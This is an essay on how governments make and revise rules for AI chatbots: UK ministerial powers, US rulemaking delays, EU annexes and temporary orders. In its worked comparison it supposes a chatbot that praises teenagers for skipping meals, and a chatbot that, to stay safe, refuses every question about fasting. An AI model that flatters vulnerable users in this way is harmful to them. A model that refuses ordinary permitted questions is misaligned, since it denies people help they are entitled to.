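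The government's case was about speed. In *Keep Kids Safe Online* (2026), the Labour MP Luke Pollard says ministers could follow the evidence and act within months, without waiting years for a new law each time technology changes. He adds that both Houses would vote on the regulations. The government has since announced that chatbots made mainly for sexual or romantic role-play will be closed to under-18s. Other chatbots will have to check a user's age before turning on sexually explicit features, the law firm CMS reports.

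England and Fox object to the breadth of the powers. The first of the two is a *Henry VIII power*, which lets ministers change an act of Parliament by regulation. It would allow them to create criminal offences, impose fees or give themselves further powers, and a future government could use it for purposes that nobody discussed in 2026. MPs can only accept or reject a regulation, so a member who agrees with a restriction but thinks the age limit should be 14 cannot amend it. Yan (2026) reported in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* that the changes could expand the regime by as much as a third.

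They also think the gain in speed is exaggerated. A regulation typically takes weeks to pass, but a short bill on one subject can also pass in weeks, and an emergency bill in days. Australia's much larger duty of care bill supports their view, since it took 78 days from public draft to passage.

Judges can strike down a regulation but not an act of Parliament, so England and Fox warn that litigation could delay a policy that rests on regulations. The same power also protects companies and users, who can go to court if they think ministers have gone too far.

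Ministers also weakened the chance to object. The consultation on children's online lives was open until 26 May, according to CMS. Lewis Silkin's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026) reported that by 6 May the government had committed to the restrictions whatever the outcome. Respondents could still influence the details but not the decision to restrict.

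| | Chinese departmental rule | Ofcom code | Regulation under the 2026 powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Explanation of the draft, but no duty to answer comments | Decision that answers respondents | Ministers explain the text to Parliament |
| Chance to object | Usually 30 days | Statute obliges Ofcom to consult | Consultation until 26 May 2026, partly after the decision |
| Independent review | Higher state bodies; judges may disregard the rule in a single case | Courts | Courts |
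| Removable official | Only superiors can dismiss | Ministers appoint Ofcom's chair, and voters can remove ministers | Voters can remove ministers |

The objection is stronger against this grant of power than against enabling powers in general. Parliament could have given ministers only the power to apply the Act's existing duties on illegal content to chatbots. That would have closed the gap that the Grok scandal exposed without letting ministers rewrite the rest of the Act.

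England and Fox propose a compromise in which a parliamentary committee would sort regulations by importance, pass most of them quickly, and send the few that make major policy to a new committee that could question ministers. MPs still could not edit a regulation, but they could approve it on condition that ministers made specified changes.

### Does procedure cause delay?

American lawyers have argued about this for more than thirty years. US federal agencies make most of their binding rules by *notice and comment*, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments and issues a final rule with an explanation. Opponents can challenge the rule in court. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that extra procedures, compulsory analysis and outside review had made this process so rigid that agencies were looking for ways around it that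 involved the public less. This became known as the *ossification* thesis. McGarity did not want to abolish consultation, and he later told the Senate that the basic model has the "great virtue" of letting affected people take part directly.

#### The Interior Department's record

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, put the claim to the test on more than 2,700 rules from the US Department of the Interior, which manages public land and wildlife, among other things. They compared proposals made between 1950 and 1975 with those made from 1976 to 1990, when rulemaking had supposedly seized up. For each period they calculated

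S(t) = proposals still not final after t days ÷ all proposals that eventually became final

About 20% of rules were still unfinished after 200 days in the early period, compared with about 60% in the later one.

| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
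| Average National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Rulemaking had clearly slowed, but the department was issuing over 50 per cent more rules a year, and fewer than one rule in a hundred took five years or longer. The slower process also gave the public fuller answers to its comments. In 1959 the National Park Service could dismiss all comments on a rule in one vague sentence, but in 1986 it used almost 6,000 words to answer comments on a rule about signs and structures in a Washington park.

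Procedure cannot explain all of the delay. Between 1974 and 1990 the Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60 per cent of its endangered species rules, though it used the same basic procedure for both. Yackee and Yackee suggest that the endangered species rules were more politically charged or needed more complex scientific evidence, and chatbot rules share both traits.

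Political demand also mattered. The Bureau of Mines usually proposed three or four rules a year. After an explosion killed 78 coal miners in 1968 and Congress passed a safety law, the bureau proposed 21 in 1971.

#### The reply

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a response by a law professor who had long accepted the thesis, objected that the study started the clock too late. Agencies spend years preparing a proposal that will survive in court. A study of 90 air pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency found an average of 4 years of work before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a rule that took two years from proposal to final text would really have taken

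2 × (4 + 1.5) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 7.3 years

This stretches figures for air pollution a long way, since a rule on fishing in a wildlife refuge surely needs less preparation than one on air pollution. Pierce's other, more damaging objection is that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes, while most of the Interior Department's rules were routine. But Pierce concedes that nobody had systematically timed the high-stakes rules.

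The evidence from other agencies is also mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study of all federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although the effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending for a long time. The median rule took twelve months from draft to final text, according to The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency*. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined 150 environmental rules and found hardly any link between White House review and how long the rules took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). But ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warned in 1993 that White House screening could unduly slow the whole system.

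Records of rules on AI and online harm also show that formal steps take up little of the time needed to make a rule. Consultation on China's deep synthesis rules took 31 of the 301 days between draft and adoption. Parliamentary scrutiny was also a small part of the process for Ofcom's amendment on intimate images. Officials spent most of the remaining time reading responses, negotiating and deciding, or waiting for Parliament to sit.

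China's leaders seem to think their own procedures are too slow for some purposes. Under revised rules in force since 1 July 2026, officials are to speed up administrative regulations that are urgent and narrow in scope, according to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). The revision does not cover departmental rules like the CAC's.

### Designs that save time without dropping safeguards

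If deciding takes longer than the formal steps, cutting those steps will save little time. A government can save more by giving officials less to decide each time, or by letting a rule bind companies while officials decide on its permanent form.

#### Outcomes in the statute, tests in an annex

Legislators can set what a rule must achieve and leave the numbers to an annex that a regulator can update. The EU's AI Act partly works this way. As adopted in 2024, it lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for general-purpose models without a new law. The European Parliament or the member states can object within three months, a period they can extend by three more, and either can withdraw the Commission's power to make these changes.

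The Act's list of banned practices cannot be changed this way, so the ban on systems that make sexual images without consent had to go through the full legislative procedure. That seems a sensible division between statute and annex. In a chatbot law, the statute would require providers to interrupt long sessions with children, and the annex would specify whether a long session lasts two hours or three.

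A regulator may still fail to update an annex. China has much the same structure, with a standard beneath its regulation on generative AI, and the standard took 611 days to replace. Changing a number can also be a policy decision, even if it looks like a technical adjustment. For example, raising the share of ordinary questions that a chatbot may refuse from 5 to 20 per cent would change what millions of people can ask about.

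#### Temporary rules that lapse unless confirmed

British drug law closely parallels AI regulation, because sellers of synthetic drugs often altered a molecule as soon as the government banned it. Since 2011 ministers have been able to ban a new substance for up to 12 months. The order takes effect at once but lapses unless both Houses approve it within 40 days, not counting long recesses. Ministers first used the power in April 2012, against a ketamine-like drug called methoxetamine. Their scientific advisers then assessed the drug, and it was permanently banned in February 2013. New drugs kept appearing, and in 2016 Parliament passed a general ban on supplying psychoactive substances, much as Australia has turned from detailed codes to a general duty of care.

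Parliament's vote to confirm a rule can come too late to have much effect. Ministers imposed England's first COVID lockdown on 26 March 2020, but the House of Commons did not vote on it until 4 May, after ministers had amended it. MPs also tend to approve regulations, and the Commons did not vote down a single one between 1979 and the pandemic. The expiry date is therefore probably a better safeguard than the vote, because ministers who want to keep the rule must make the case for it again.

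#### Consultation after adoption

Yackee and Yackee recount that in September 1982 the US Fish and Wildlife Service issued an interim rule changing how it set hunting and fishing seasons in its refuges, and took comments afterward. Permanent rules followed two years later for hunting and almost three years later for fishing. Until then, the interim rule stayed in force even if someone had a good objection to it.

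Some agencies ask for comments on a rule they have already issued and never respond to them. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had requested comments on 77 major rules in its sample that they had issued without a prior proposal, and had published no response for 26 of them. Officials who have adopted a rule also have a reason to defend it, and companies that have paid to comply may want to keep it. A government could limit these problems by making interim rules expire unless officials publish responses to the comments by a fixed date.

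#### Evaluation with consequences

China's 2017 procedures call for assessments after adoption, which can lead to revision or repeal, but no assessment has yet produced a new version of an AI regulation. Australia's compulsory review did lead to a new law, though slowly.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás describes an experimental law as one that applies for a limited time, often to a limited group, and that legislators evaluate before deciding whether to extend it to everyone. Lawyers object that such a law treats similar people differently and makes the law less predictable. Ranchordás answers that it can meet both objections if legislators state its purpose, duration and method of evaluation at the start. France settled part of this argument in 2003 by amending its constitution to allow experimental provisions with a limited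 purpose and duration. In later work on sandboxes, Ranchordás criticised experiments with poorly chosen participants and no clear test of success.

The main weakness of a sandbox is that companies volunteer for it. For chatbots, an experimental law could fix this by requiring every large provider to try different reminder intervals on randomly chosen users and report the results. The difference in treatment would be small and brief. Legislators should not run such an experiment on crisis referrals, because one group would get weaker protection against a serious harm.

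In *Learning from Difference* (2008), a study of the European Union, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described a version without an end date, which they call *experimentalist governance*. Central and local bodies agree on broad goals, and the local bodies choose their own methods. In return, the local bodies report their results and defend them against those of their peers, and everyone uses the comparison to revise the goals and methods. Under the EU's law on water quality, a common example, member states share the goal of healthy rivers and lakes, and national officials compare how they measure and achieve it.

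Sabel and Zeitlin expect this design to work where nobody knows the best answer in advance and no single actor can impose one. American states meet both conditions on chatbots. They have agreed on reminders and crisis procedures but differ on age checks and clinical advice. However, their results are not compared, because no body requires the states to report them in a common form. The design's weak point is democratic control, because officials who answer to one another may be answering to other specialists rather than to the public. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that officials who must justify their choices against better results elsewhere are under more pressure than those who only have to show that they followed instructions.

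### A worked comparison

As an illustration, suppose that after an update a popular chatbot begins to praise teenagers who tell it they have skipped meals. On day 0 a children's hospital warns the government. Assume that officials in every system need 30 days to draft a rule, that existing law does not cover the problem, and that the company changes nothing until a rule binds it.

The first design is a Chinese departmental rule made as quickly as the 2026 companion rules. The second is a code under an imagined act that covers chatbots, amended as quickly as Ofcom's measure on intimate images. The third is a temporary order modelled on the drug bans. Unlike those bans, it gives companies 21 days' notice, as an Ofcom code does, and its 12 months run from the day it binds them. Officials consult while it is in force.

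| Step | Departmental rule | Code | Temporary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials publish a text | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Officials adopt it | Day 134 | Day 352 | Day 30 |
| Elected members vote, or lose the chance to object | Never | Day 406 at the earliest | By day 70 |
| The rule binds the company | Day 230 | Day 487 | Day 51 |
| The rule expires | No date | No date | Day 416 |

If the chatbot praises 1,000 such teenagers a day, it does so 51,000 times before the temporary order binds the company, 230,000 times before the Chinese rule does and 487,000 times before the code does. Real companies often act before a rule binds them. X changed Grok nine days after Ofcom contacted it, so a public warning on day 0 might achieve more than any of the three.

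However, the temporary order could expire before a permanent code replaces it. If officials begin work on the code on day 30 and take as long as Ofcom did, it takes effect on day 487, which is 71 days after the order expires. Parliament could allow one renewal, subject to another vote. Otherwise, officials would have to reach their decision in 251 days instead of 322.

Suppose the rule is a mistake. To be safe, the company makes its chatbot refuse every question about fasting, including those from Muslims during Ramadan and patients preparing for a blood test. Under the temporary order, complaints reach officials while they are still consulting, and the rule ends by day 416 even if nobody acts. Ofcom could correct a code in about three weeks if it considered the change minor and the minister agreed, but a larger correction might take another 457 days. Chinese officials could tell the company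 within days to relax its filter. But a newcomer would still find the original text, and no court could annul it.

How long the temporary order can apply without a vote also depends on the parliamentary calendar. If ministers make it in late July, just before the summer recess, the 40 days stop running until Parliament returns, and the company could be bound by it well into the autumn before members vote.
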